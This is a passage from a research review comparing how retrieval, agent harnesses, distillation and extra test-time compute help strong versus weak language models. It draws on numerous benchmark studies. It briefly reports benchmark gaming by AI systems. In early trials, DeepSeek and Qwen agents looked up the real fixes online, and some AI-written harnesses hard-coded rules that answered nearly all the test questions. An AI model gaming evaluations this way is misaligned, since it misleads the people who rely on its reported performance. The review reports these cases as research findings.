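The signs of *δ* and *ζ* depended on how Singh and colleagues measured error. They first used perplexity, which falls as the model gives the correct answer a higher probability, and found that smaller models and those with less pretraining gained more from retrieval on seven of nine tests. But when they used the share of wrong choices, larger models and those with more pretraining gained more on all six multiple-choice tests they could fit. On one set of easy science questions, ten times as much pretraining per parameter reduced the perplexity gain by about a fifth but tripled the accuracy gain.

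A passage about the right topic can make all the answer options more likely, including the wrong ones. Singh and colleagues found the reversal once they compared the correct option with the wrong ones. Small models may benefit from the topic without being able to tell which option the passage supports. A floor effect probably contributes too, since the smallest models have little ability to choose correctly with or without a passage. The accuracy analysis excludes Natural Questions and SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, because the models' scores on them barely changed.

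Fang, Voice and colleagues (2025), in *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier*, started roughly where that study stopped. They trained five models and let them retrieve from the same collection used for pretraining. These are the results on MMLU:

| Parameters | Without retrieval | With retrieval | Gain in points | Errors removed | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
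| 6.4 billion | 48.7% | 60.6% | 11.9 | 23% | 5.3 |
| 12.6 billion | 60.2% | 69.4% | 9.2 | 23% | 7.2 |
| 23.3 billion | 66.2% | 74.1% | 7.9 | 23% | 4.7 |
| 36.8 billion | 71.1% | 77.8% | 6.7 | 23% | 4.2 |
| 77.8 billion | 76.3% | 81.9% | 5.5 | 23% | 2.9 |

The gain in points halved, the compute-equivalent gain rose and then fell, and the share of errors removed stayed the same. In the formula, that share is *r* − *dm*/(1 − *m*), so it would have fallen as *m* rose if *r* and *d* were fixed and *d* was substantial. Either retrieval spoiled very few correct answers, or the larger models used the passages better by just enough to keep the share constant.

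The two studies' results are compatible if accuracy gains from retrieval first grow with model strength and then shrink, as gains from majority voting do. Below 3 billion parameters, a better model can make better use of a retrieved passage. Above 6 billion, a better model mainly leaves fewer wrong answers for retrieval to correct. The exact turning point is unknown because the studies used different tests.

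Both studies also show that models don't memorize everything in their training data. Fang and colleagues got similar MMLU results when they limited the datastore to about as much data as each model was pretrained on. For Singh and colleagues' larger models, retrieving text already used in pretraining gave 72 to 92 percent of the perplexity gain from retrieving new text. Retrieval therefore duplicates only what a model can recall, which is much less than the text it was trained on.

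Fang and colleagues also tested retrieval with majority voting, using Llama 3.1 8B. On MMLU, voting alone added 3.7 points, retrieval alone added 6.1, and both together added 9.4, close to the sum of 9.8. On MATH-500, the joint gain of 15.6 points slightly exceeded the sum of 15.3. The two gains overlapped very little, probably because voting corrects unreliable reasoning while retrieval supplies missing information. By contrast, retrieval overlapped with fine-tuning in the farming experiment under the stricter grading.

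Achieving these gains takes extra compute and money. For Singh and colleagues' smallest model, preparing the largest datastore took almost 12 times as much compute as training the model; for their largest model, it took about a quarter as much. *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?* (2026) warns that using fewer training tokens may not lower the total cost, since search, storage and longer prompts also cost money.

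### Information absent from training

If a fact never appeared in the training data and the model can't infer or guess it, *m* is zero and the formula reduces to *r*. More parameters can only help the model use a document that contains last week's sales figures or a private medical record, not supply the facts themselves, so the gain from retrieval should stay the same or grow as models get stronger. This is consistent with RETRO's improvement on later Wikipedia articles at every model size, and with Llama 3 8B's large gain on recent news when the prompt included the event.

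The size of *r* depends heavily on the documents. SimpleQA's facts are mostly obscure rather than absent from training, but Llama 3.1 8B could recall so few that the effect is nearly the same as if they were absent. Fang and colleagues raised its score from 1.5 to 74.0 percent with retrieval. The same model scored 55.4 percent with only a standard 2023 copy of Wikipedia, and 69.0 percent with only a newer copy that preserved more tables and fact boxes. Adding the web pages that the question writers had used as sources raised its score to 85.2 percent.

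Facts that change after training are a harder case, because a strong model may confidently give the old answer from memory. *M4-RAG* (2025), which tests questions about images across many languages and cultures, reports that larger models relied less on retrieved evidence and eventually scored as well or better without it. Reasoning models continued to benefit from retrieval up to larger sizes. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in LLMs for Mental Health* (2026), retrieval helped the small model GPT-4.1 nano classify risk as well as larger models, which gained little from retrieval and sometimes changed a correct classification to a wrong one. Neither test isolates changed facts, but favoring memory over documents would be harmful when the document is right and the memory is out of date.

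### Research that takes many searches

Looking up one fact requires little skill from the main model, because the question usually works as a search query. *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025) instead tests research questions on a fixed collection of documents, where each answer depends on evidence from several sources. With the whole question as the query, the best search program placed only 14.5 percent of the evidence documents in its top five results, and a standard keyword search placed 1.2 percent. To answer such questions, an agent has to break them into parts, write its own queries and use what it finds to decide what to look for next.

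The rescue rate *r* therefore depends on the agent's skill at every step. As in other long tasks, the success rates of the steps multiply, so a model that is slightly better at each step can answer far more questions. A stronger model could gain more than a weaker one from the same search program, even if it remembers more facts.

Existing results suggest but don't prove that stronger models gain more from retrieval. In the delegation experiments, GPT-5 scored about twice as high as Qwen3-Coder on research across 1,000 documents. GPT-5 probably gained more from the documents, since the questions combine obscure evidence from several sources and it is unlikely that GPT-5 could answer far more of them from memory. A direct test would run weak and strong models on the same questions with and without search.

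The quality of the search software, or harness, matters more as the collection grows. *CORE* (2026) compares two harnesses, both running GPT-5.4. The better one led by 3.5 points on the standard BrowseComp-Plus collection and by 12.3 points on a collection of 553 million documents. Its lead also widened on the larger collection with Tongyi-DeepResearch, a 30-billion-parameter open model, so this benefit is not limited to the strongest models.

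## Experiments that pair many models with several harnesses

To find out whether a better harness helps strong models more than weak ones, researchers run many models in several harnesses on the same tasks. In some experiments published in 2026, switching harnesses changed a model's score by 28 points or more, but in another, it usually made no more difference than rerunning the same one.

Three harnesses recur in these studies. mini-SWE-agent gives the model little more than a command line. OpenCode and Claude Code are full products, with tools for searching and editing files, long instructions, and automatic shortening of conversations that grow too long. Wang and Huang's comparison of very small models was inconclusive about whether the harness matters more as models grow. The studies in this section mostly use much stronger models.

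### A prediction about stronger models

Before collecting any data, Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, predicted that stronger models would be less sensitive to the harness. GAIA is a set of questions that require web searches, files and several steps of work. Five models attempted 53 easier and 86 harder questions three times each, in three harnesses:

- **ReAct** alternates reasoning and actions in a single loop.
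- **Planner-actor-rater** splits the work into three roles, all played by the same model. One plans, one acts and one checks the answer.
- **Planner-then-executor** has the model write a complete plan without tools, then start afresh and carry it out.

The table shows the gap in points between each model's best and worst harness. The last column compares only the two planning harnesses.

| Model | Easier, all runs | Easier, without faulty runs | Harder, all runs | Harder, without faulty runs | Harder, planning harnesses only, without faulty runs |
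|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 23.3 | 25.0 | 20.2 | 26.2 | 26.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.9 | 13.4 | 9.7 | 22.1 | 3.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.6 | 2.9 | 14.0 | 27.9 | 1.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.7 | 5.7 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 5.8 | 5.8 | 4.3 |

Without the faulty runs, the prediction holds for the Claude models on the easier questions. But on the harder questions, Opus, the strongest of the three, has the widest gap of all, in both log-odds and points. Starace concluded that sensitivity to the harness does not reliably shrink as models improve.

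That conclusion depends on how one treats 314 faulty runs. Anthropic's servers had started to return an error code that the client software could not read, and these runs ended without an answer. All of them involved Claude models in the two planning harnesses. Counting them as wrong understates those harnesses' performance, but excluding them may overstate it, because the fault tended to occur after the software had trimmed a long conversation, and long conversations probably come from hard questions. Opus's true gap is therefore probably between 14 and 28 points.

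ReAct also lacked the search tool and text editor that both planning harnesses had, though it did have a web browser. Nearly all of Opus's gap is between ReAct and the other two, so it could come from the tools as much as from the way the harness organises the work. Between the planning harnesses, which had identical tools, Opus's scores differ by 1.3 points and Haiku's by 26.2. This fairer comparison supports the original prediction within the Claude family, though Gemini's 10.9-point difference fits it less well.

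Starace had planned to run the models with reasoning on but switched it off to control costs, which may have changed the gaps. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, switched off reasoning in a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model on 45 hard programming tasks. Its score fell by 11 points in mini-SWE-agent and rose by 2 to 3 points in Claude Code and OpenCode. A harness that makes a model plan may partly replace reasoning that the model would otherwise do unprompted.

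### Repairing software and building it

The type of task may determine which models benefit. *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared mini-SWE-agent with OpenCode on three kinds of programming work, using five Qwen and five DeepSeek models, also without reasoning.

The first was issue repair, in which an agent fixes a reported fault in existing software and tests check the result. On 300 such tasks from SWE-bench Pro, OpenCode's lead over mini-SWE-agent fell steadily from 6.00 points with the weakest Qwen model to 2.67 with the strongest. Among the DeepSeek models, the lead was slight with the oldest, DeepSeek-R1, larger with the middle ones, and only 0.6 points with the newest, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Hu and colleagues suggest that a model can be too weak to use a complex harness or too strong to need one.

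They also found that the advantage of a better harness shrank in published scores on SWE-bench Verified, an older set of repair tasks. The OpenHands harness beat mini-SWE-agent by 13.6 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and by 5.5 points with its successor, Claude 4 Sonnet. The advantage also shrank on two other scales, with the share of errors removed falling from 29 to 16 percent and the gain in log-odds from 0.57 to 0.25.

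The other two tests were more open-ended. In ProgramBench, the agent has to rebuild a whole program after experimenting with a working copy, which can take tens of thousands of lines of code. In GitTaskBench, it has to work out how to use existing software to reach a practical goal. The pattern reversed on these two tests. On ProgramBench, only the newest models, such as Qwen3.7-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, consistently did better with OpenCode. On GitTaskBench, the Qwen models began to benefit from it at Qwen3.6-Max and the DeepSeek models at DeepSeek-V3.1.

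Hu and colleagues argue that a strong model can manage repair with a command line because repair follows a fairly fixed routine and usually changes only a few functions. Developers may also have trained newer models on this kind of task. Rebuilding a program involves far more decisions about what to examine and in what order, and a richer harness can help with these if the model can use it.

Research tasks do not fit this explanation well. *Act As a Real Researcher* (Wang, Lv et al., 2026) tested 16 pairings of model and harness on 82 tasks of the kind a research intern might do, some of them open-ended. Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest model, scored 68.3 percent in mini-SWE-agent and 62.2 percent in Claude Code. That five-task difference is too small to establish that the simpler harness is better, but it gives no sign that a strong model needs the richer one for open-ended work.

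### Components added alone and together

Hu and colleagues built NanoHarness, a version of mini-SWE-agent with optional components, to find out where OpenCode's advantage on ProgramBench came from. They ran it on all 200 tasks with two strong models. The table gives the change in points from plain mini-SWE-agent, which scored 42.88 with Qwen3.7-Max and 45.14 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

| Change to the harness | Qwen3.7-Max | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
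|---|---|---|
| Add tools for reading, editing and finding files | +4.57 | +3.54 |
| Add subagents designed for this task | +5.91 | +4.46 |
| Add compression of long conversations | −4.86 | −3.85 |
| Add all components (NanoHarness) | +7.37 | +6.21 |
| Use OpenCode instead | +8.80 | +7.34 |
| Use Claude Code instead | +9.45 | +7.62 |

Explicit planning and a library of written procedures gave smaller gains. General-purpose subagents, with roles such as "architecture design", lowered the scores.

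The separate gains from the file tools and the task-specific subagents sum to 10.48 points for Qwen and 8.00 for DeepSeek, more than the full set gained. This may not mean that the two components overlap, because the full set also contains two components that lowered performance when used alone. Subtracting the loss caused by compression, one of those two, brings the sums down to 5.62 and 4.15, less than the full set's gains. Hu and colleagues did not test the two best components as a pair, which would have shown whether they overlap.

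Compression may have done less harm in the full set than it did by itself. Used alone, it cut the text sent to the models by 54 and 77 percent and probably removed requirements that the agent needed later. NanoHarness sent slightly more text than plain mini-SWE-agent. Its subagents keep separate histories, so the main conversation may have needed less compression.

The useful components changed how the agent explored the program it had to copy. In one task, the agent ran 133 experiments on the original program with the simpler mini-SWE-agent harness and passed 25 percent of the tests, while with NanoHarness it ran 43 and passed 68 percent. In another, it ran 3 experiments with mini-SWE-agent and passed 62 percent, while with NanoHarness it ran 45 and passed 75 percent. These are chosen examples, but across all tasks NanoHarness also made very low and very high numbers of experiments less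 common.

### Reruns as a yardstick

An agent rarely takes exactly the same steps twice, so two runs of the same model in the same harness solve somewhat different sets of tasks. Most of these experiments include only one run of each pairing and therefore cannot separate this variation from the effect of the harness. Liu and Han repeated many of their runs to measure the variation.

One study tested seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode on SWE-bench Verified. All seven models attempted the 45 hardest tasks, and four of them also attempted 447 other tasks. The agents had no internet access because, in early trials, DeepSeek and Qwen models had looked up the real fix online in 312 of 439 runs.

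No harness led consistently. On the hardest tasks, each of the three harnesses was best with two of the seven models, and Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent tied on the remaining one. Averaged over the models, the harnesses were within 1.5 points of one another. Liu and Han found that changing the harness typically switched 13 percent of the tasks between pass and fail, the same share as running the agent again with nothing changed. Changing the model switched 26 percent.

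The larger set of tasks allows closer comparisons. Two numbers in a cell are two runs.

| Harness | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Claude Opus 5.5 (391 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 69.7% | 78.2% | 82.7%, 84.0% | 95.1% |
| mini-SWE-agent | 71.5%, 70.3% | 79.3% | 82.7%, 80.9% | 93.1% |
| OpenCode | 66.6% | 70.1% | 82.9%, 84.3% | 93.4% |

Three harnesses give three pairs to compare for each model, or twelve in all. For eight of these, the 90 percent interval lies within 5 points of zero, so a difference of more than 5 points is unlikely. The other four all involve OpenCode with a Qwen model. The DeepSeek column shows that a single run can mislead. In the first run, the three harnesses were within 0.2 points of one another. In the second, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 3.4 points, a statistically significant difference that disappeared when Liu and Han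 combined the two runs.

These results do not establish that the harness matters either more or less for stronger models. Scores vary across harnesses by 2.0 points for Opus, the strongest model, and by 9.2 points for Qwen3.8-27B, but Opus had few errors left to remove. Changing from each model's worst harness to its best removes 29 percent of Opus's errors and 31 percent of Qwen3.8-27B's. The Opus difference is also small enough to be chance.

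Reruns also cast doubt on the decline that Hu and colleagues found among Qwen models. The lead fell from 6.00 points (18 of 300 tasks) to 2.67 points (8 tasks). If 13 percent of outcomes change from run to run on those tasks too, chance typically moves each lead by about 2 points and the difference between two leads by about 3, which is nearly as much as the 3.3-point drop.

In February 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reached a result similar to Liu and Han's on different tasks. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes about half the time. Critics had suggested that METR's simple harnesses understate what models can do. METR therefore ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code as well as in ReAct, and GPT-5 in OpenAI's Codex as well as in Triframe, which has subagents propose and rate each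 action. It then recalculated the time horizons many times on random resamples of the data. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7 percent of the resamples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5 percent. Neither difference is statistically significant. Quadrupling the token budget for Opus in Claude Code, to 32 million tokens, barely changed the model's time horizon.

These products may do better in ordinary use, since their makers designed them to work alongside a person. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering further help, although there was no user. In METR's preliminary measurements, Opus 4.5 also did better in ReAct than in Triframe. Starace loosely modelled the planner-actor-rater harness on Triframe, so this is another reason to suspect that the large gap for Opus 4.7 on GAIA came more from the search tool than from the division into roles.

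### Poor matches between a model and a harness

Some differences are too large to be noise, and these tend to be specific to one pairing of model and harness. Qwen3.8-27B did 8 to 9 points worse in OpenCode than in the other two harnesses. Its replies sometimes hit OpenCode's length limit. OpenCode does not prompt the model to continue after that, so 34 runs ended this way, and 33 of them failed. The same model hit Claude Code's limit in 52 runs, but Claude Code prompted it to continue, and only one run ended there. When Liu and Han raised OpenCode's limit and reran 73 affected tasks twice, successes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146. This is consistent with the limit having lowered the model's score, though the increase is not quite statistically significant.

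OpenCode had both the largest lead and the largest deficit. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, it solved 27 of the 45 hardest tasks in each of two runs, while mini-SWE-agent solved 21 and 20. This 14-point lead is the largest in 21 comparisons, so some of it is probably luck. On the other tasks, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by less than 2 points with the same model.

The differences are much larger among small coding models. *Pairing Matters* (Zhao, Poskitt and Lo, 2026) tested three models, each small enough to fit on a single chip, in six harnesses. The table shows how many of 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks each pairing solved.

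| Model | OpenCode | OpenHands | mini-SWE-agent | SWE-agent | AutoCodeRover | Agentless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 61 | 63 | 57 | 22 | 19 | 39 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 51 | 42 | 49 | 51 | 28 | 23 |
| Devstral-Small | 44 | 54 | 22 | 31 | 27 | 17 |

The gap between the best and worst harness is 44 points for Qwen3-Coder-Next, 28 for GLM-4.7-Flash and 37 for Devstral-Small. Zhao and colleagues ran each pairing only once, but chance could not produce gaps this large. The gaps are partly so large because AutoCodeRover and Agentless guide the model through fixed stages, and the researchers left out the stages that test a repair. Among the four harnesses that let the model choose its own actions, the gap falls to 9 points for GLM-4.7-Flash but is still 41 for Qwen3-Coder-Next and 32 for Devstral-Small.

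The remaining gaps come from a few bad pairings. SWE-agent tied for the best result when running GLM-4.7-Flash but solved only 22 tasks when running Qwen3-Coder-Next. The agent stalled, repeated useless actions or exhausted its budget in 95 percent of that pairing's failures, compared with 32 percent of the same model's failures in OpenHands. Devstral-Small, whose developers worked with the makers of OpenHands, did best in that harness.

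The way an experiment is set up can also make a model and a harness seem incompatible. Liu and Han cite a study in which one harness scored 19.1 percent with a minimal connection to the test and 73.4 percent with a complete one. But training can create a real mismatch. In another study they cite, models fine-tuned on runs from one harness lost up to 29 points when moved to another.

### The same two harnesses in three studies

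Three of the grids include both OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, so their results are easier to compare than they appear from the headline figures. The table shows OpenCode's lead in points, with negative numbers where mini-SWE-agent did better.

| Tasks and study | Model | OpenCode's lead |
|---|---|---|
| **Repair, SWE-bench Pro (Hu and colleagues)** | Qwen3-Max | 6.0 |
| | Qwen3.7-Max | 2.7 |
| | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.6 |
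| **Repair, larger set (Liu and Han)** | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | −4.7 |
| | Qwen3.8-27B | −9.2 |
| | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1.8 |
| | Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.3 |
| **Repair, 100 tasks (Zhao and colleagues)** | Qwen3-Coder-Next | 4 |
| | GLM-4.7-Flash | 2 |
| | Devstral-Small | 22 |
| **Building programs (Hu and colleagues)** | Qwen3.7-Max | 8.8 |
| | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 7.3 |

On repair tasks, eight of the ten differences between harnesses are 6 points or less in either direction. The exceptions are Qwen3.8-27B, which ran into OpenCode's length limit, and Devstral-Small, which often got stuck in mini-SWE-agent. For the three strongest models in these rows, Qwen3.7-Max, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Claude Opus 5.5, the difference is less than 3 points. The studies therefore largely agree that two competent harnesses give similar repair scores unless something in one of them interferes with the model.

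Weaker models may make more mistakes, such as breaking a required format or repeating a failed action. The harness would then matter more for them on average, but without a smooth trend. This explanation fits Haiku's poor results in Starace's planner-then-executor harness. But when the task was building programs, OpenCode raised two strong models' scores by 7 to 9 points. That result comes from one study and one benchmark, so it needs to be replicated.

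### Baselines and cost

The measured effect of a harness also depends on which harness it is compared with. In *Just a Wrapper?* (2026), Gundlach, Brown and colleagues reanalysed the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which lists scores and costs for 18 models on tests that include web browsing, science and programming. For most tests, the leaderboard has results from a general-purpose harness and from one specialised for that test. The specialised harness usually raised accuracy, and in the best cases it matched the general-purpose harness's accuracy at about a hundredth of the cost. Gundlach and colleagues note that these gains are relative to one particular general-purpose harness, and that many specialised harnesses would have looked far better against a baseline without any tools. Some specialised harnesses may also be too closely tailored to their own test to work elsewhere.

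On ScienceAgentBench, the specialised harness made every model cheaper to run and more accurate. On GAIA, switching harnesses helped some models and hurt others, and two randomly chosen models had only a 58 percent chance of ranking in the same order after the switch. Some of this reordering may be noise, as in other experiments without systematic reruns.

Gundlach and colleagues also found that, after removing the effect of price, the harness explained more of the variation in scores than the model did. Stronger models usually cost more, so this adjustment probably also removes part of the difference between models. The result therefore does not mean that choosing a harness matters more than choosing a model. Liu and Han cite a benchmark, *Agents' Last Exam*, that did not adjust for price. Its scores varied by 4.9 points across five harnesses with one model, and by 16.8 points across twelve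 models in one harness.

Harnesses with nearly equal scores can differ greatly in cost. With GLM-5.3-Flash on the hardest repair tasks, each solved task cost about three times as much in Claude Code as in OpenCode, with no detectable gain. With Claude Opus 5.5, the most expensive harness cost only 14 percent more per solved task than the cheapest. Claude Code sends about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every step, compared with about 800 for mini-SWE-agent. But a simple harness is not always cheaper. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent used the most tokens because it took 141 steps per task, compared with 104 in Claude Code, and every step resends the conversation so far.

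Such a difference in token use can become a difference in score when runs are limited. When Liu and Han let every run finish, the three harnesses scored within 0.2 points of one another with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. They then recounted the same runs, treating any that had produced more than about 7,900 tokens as failures. Claude Code kept 53.5 percent, OpenCode 49.2 percent and mini-SWE-agent 33.7 percent. Limits may have affected other grids in the same way. Hu and colleagues cut the maximum number of steps on ProgramBench from 1,000 to 300, and on repair tasks OpenCode made up to twice as many tool calls per step as mini-SWE-agent. Part of OpenCode's lead on the longest programs could therefore come from doing more before reaching the limit.

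## Whether weak models catch up with strong ones

When a small model with some enhancement is reported to beat a much larger one, the larger model usually lacks the enhancement. To find out whether the small model has caught up, researchers have to give the enhancement to both.

Suppose a weak model scores 30 percent and a strong one 50 percent, and an enhancement adds 25 points to one model and 15 to the other.

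| | Plain | Enhanced, weak model gains more | Enhanced, strong model gains more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 30% | 55% | 45% |
| Strong model | 50% | 65% | 75% |
| Gap in points | 20 | 10 | 30 |

Suppose a weak model scores 30 percent and a strong one scores 50 percent. If enhancements add 25 points to the weak model and 15 to the strong one, the weak model beats the plain strong model, 55 to 50, but still trails the enhanced one by 10 points, half the original gap. If the gains are reversed, the gap grows to 30 points. A weak model can also pass the plain strong one while falling further behind the enhanced one. For example, gains of 25 points for the weak model and 35 for the strong one would leave them at 55 and 85 percent.

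A customer who needs a fixed level of performance only needs to know how well the weak model performs with the enhancement. The same is true of an evaluator who worries that a freely available model will reach a dangerous level of performance. A company that wants to know how long its lead will last has to compare the weak and strong models when both have the enhancement.

### Harnesses that other models write

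In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, AI models wrote harnesses to help GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, answer four sets of "theory of mind" questions. These questions ask what characters in a story believe or want, such as where someone will look for an object that was moved while they were away. Each model that wrote a harness could study 5 percent of the questions with their answers before its harness was run on the full test of 3,900.

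Without a harness, GPT-5.4-mini scored 48.8 percent and the larger GPT-5.4 scored 61.9 percent. Eleven models wrote harnesses for GPT-5.4-mini, counting Claude Opus 4.7 four times because it ran at four levels of reasoning effort. With harnesses from ten of them, GPT-5.4-mini's average passed that of GPT-5.4 without a harness, by 5.6 points when Codex-5.3 wrote them and by 25.6 points when GPT-5.5 did. Only Grok-0.1's harnesses fell short, at 56.3 percent. The best single run reached 91.2 percent and beat GPT-5.4 on all four tests. GPT-5.4-mini scored 68.1 percent with harnesses it had written itself, so it could pass GPT-5.4 without help from a stronger model.

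These results do not show that GPT-5.4-mini caught up with GPT-5.4, because GPT-5.4 was never given a harness. They are also weaker evidence about GPT-5.4-mini than they appear, because in two runs that scored 87.9 and 90.3 percent, fixed rules in the harness answered at least 99 percent of the questions.

Five of the builders also wrote harnesses for a stronger model, Gemini 3.5 Flash. On average, these raised Gemini from 76.1 to 87.1 percent, while the same builders' harnesses for GPT-5.4-mini raised it from 48.8 to 75.0 percent. The gap between the two models narrowed from 27 points to 12, and by a third when measured in log-odds. Nearly all of Gemini's gain came from one test, BigToM, where it had started no better than GPT-5.4-mini. On the two tests where Gemini already scored 82 and 98 percent, the harnesses slightly lowered its average.

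Qian, Liu and Ji (2026), in *UserHarness*, gave the same human-designed harness to both GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.4. It builds a record of what each character has seen and believes, then checks every answer option against that record. They also tried a prompt that asked the model to organise its own reasoning in a similar way. These are average scores on five theory-of-mind tests:

| Model | Plain | Prompt only | Harness |
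|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.7% | 37.6% | 92.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 58.6% | 62.4% | 95.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.6% | 77.7% | 95.6% |

The harness cut GPT-5.4's lead over GPT-5.4-mini from 14 points to 0.5 and its lead over Llama from 22 points to 3. The prompt widened them to 15 and 40 points. A likely reason is that the harness does much of the reasoning in code, while the prompt leaves it to the model, and Llama could not reliably keep the record this requires.

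The tests also made it easy for weak models to catch up. Rules with no model scored 75.6 percent, more than plain GPT-5.4, although Qian and colleagues had refined the rules by looking at the test questions (but not the answers). On Hi-ToM, one of the five tests, the rules alone scored 86.4 percent, and the models in the table scored within half a point of that when they used the harness. The models scored about the same there because the answers hardly depended on which model was running.

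### Learning from a stronger model

Distillation helps weaker models more than the strongest one because it requires a better model as the teacher. The strongest model has no such teacher, so its developer can't use distillation to restore its lead. But a student that only copies its teacher will rarely surpass it.

In an early attempt to imitate a stronger model, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models with up to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT answers collected from the web. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* reports that crowd workers rated about 70 percent of the resulting answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But the training lowered the 13-billion-parameter model's score on Natural Questions from 20 to 15 percent, while ChatGPT scored 31 percent. The model had mostly copied ChatGPT's style, including its confident tone and habit of writing lists,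 rather than its knowledge.

Narrow imitation worked much better. When Gudibande and colleagues instead trained the same model on about 6,000 questions and answers that ChatGPT had written in the style of the test, it scored 27 percent, which cut the gap from 11 points to 4. They concluded that matching ChatGPT across all subjects would take an enormous and far more varied dataset, and that improving the base model would be more effective.

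Developers did later collect very large datasets, at least for reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes six models that DeepSeek fine-tuned on 800,000 examples generated with R1, its 671-billion-parameter reasoning model. On AIME 2024, the fine-tuned 32-billion-parameter model scored 72.6 percent and R1 scored 79.8 percent. A model of the same size trained with reinforcement learning instead of R1's examples scored 47.0 percent.

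Even this success was uneven across subjects. The smallest distilled model, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 28.9 percent on AIME, about three times GPT-4o's 9.3 percent. But it trailed GPT-4o by about 16 points on both the science test GPQA Diamond (33.8 versus 49.9 percent) and the programming test LiveCodeBench.

Small models may also learn less from the best available training data. *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2025) compares models of several sizes trained on two sets of solutions to 7,500 maths problems. One set has short solutions, and the other has long ones from a reasoning model, with doubts and changes of approach. The table gives average scores on five maths tests for models from the Qwen2.5 family.

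| Parameters of the student | Short solutions | Long solutions | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 19.5% | 14.8% | −4.7 |
| 1.5 billion | 34.2% | 27.0% | −7.2 |
| 3 billion | 43.4% | 40.3% | −3.1 |
| 7 billion | 47.2% | 48.9% | +1.7 |
| 32 billion | 59.3% | 73.0% | +13.7 |

The largest student led the 1.5-billion-parameter one by 25 points after training on short solutions and by 46 after training on long ones. Llama students showed the same split, with the change occurring between 3 and 8 billion parameters. So distillation can bring students closer to their teacher while widening the gap between larger and smaller students.

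The difficulty is probably not a fixed limit of small models. DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter model learned from long reasoning when trained on far more examples. Li and colleagues found that a small model specialised in maths had a smaller disadvantage, and they suspect that missing subject knowledge is a main cause. Training the 3-billion-parameter model on one long solution for every four short ones raised its score to 45.9 percent, higher than training on either kind alone.

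### More compute at the time of use

A small model can make many attempts at a problem with the compute a large model uses for one answer. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) tested this approach on competition maths, comparing a version of Google's PaLM 2 with a model about 14 times larger. The small model either revised its answers repeatedly or searched among partial solutions, guided by a verifier that scored each step. The larger model answered once, and total compute, including training, was the same for both.

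The small model did better than the larger one on easier problems and on many of medium difficulty. On the hardest problems, defined as those the small model solved least often in 2,048 attempts, extra compute helped very little, and using a larger model worked better.

The outcome also depended on how much people would use the models. Suppose both models train on the same amount of text, and each token takes about 6 operations per parameter in training and about 2 in generation. If the larger model generates a tenth as many tokens in use as it was trained on, the small model can generate about 400 times as many tokens per answer as the larger one for the same total compute. This falls to about 18 times if the larger model generates ten times as many tokens as it was trained on. Accordingly, Snell and colleagues found that heavy use favoured the larger model on hard questions, while the small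 model kept its advantage on easy ones.

*Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reports more extreme results. With a search method adapted to each model and problem, a 1-billion-parameter model beat a 405-billion-parameter one on MATH-500, and a 7-billion-parameter model beat both DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1 on MATH-500 and AIME 2024. The best search method depended heavily on the separate model that scored the solutions, so some of the ability may have come from the scorer. The results also don't show how far ahead the larger models would be with the same search.

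DeepSeek's results allow that comparison for majority voting, because *DeepSeek-R1* includes scores with and without it for both weak and strong models on AIME 2024:

| Model | One answer | Majority vote | R1's lead, one answer | R1's lead, majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 13.4% | 70.5 | 73.3 |
| Distilled, 1.5 billion parameters | 28.9% | 52.7% | 50.9 | 34.0 |
| Distilled, 7 billion parameters | 55.5% | 83.3% | 24.3 | 3.4 |
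| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8% | 86.7% | | |

With voting, the distilled 7-billion-parameter model scored 83.3 percent, which beat R1 without voting (79.8 percent) but trailed R1 with voting by 3.4 points, or one problem out of 30. GPT-4o did not catch up at all, because its right answers were too rare to win many votes. Voting therefore narrowed the gap only for models that already solved a fair share of the problems.

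More attempts may also be useless when a small model lacks a fact it needs. *Knowing When Thinking Is Not Enough* (2026) considers two reasons why small reasoning models fail even with ample room to think: they may not notice that an approach is failing, or they may need information that they can't recover by reasoning. Better training could help them notice failing approaches, but supplying missing information requires retrieval or a model that knows more.

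### Whether the advantage spreads or concentrates

These comparisons also bear on whether small developers can compete with the companies that train the largest models.

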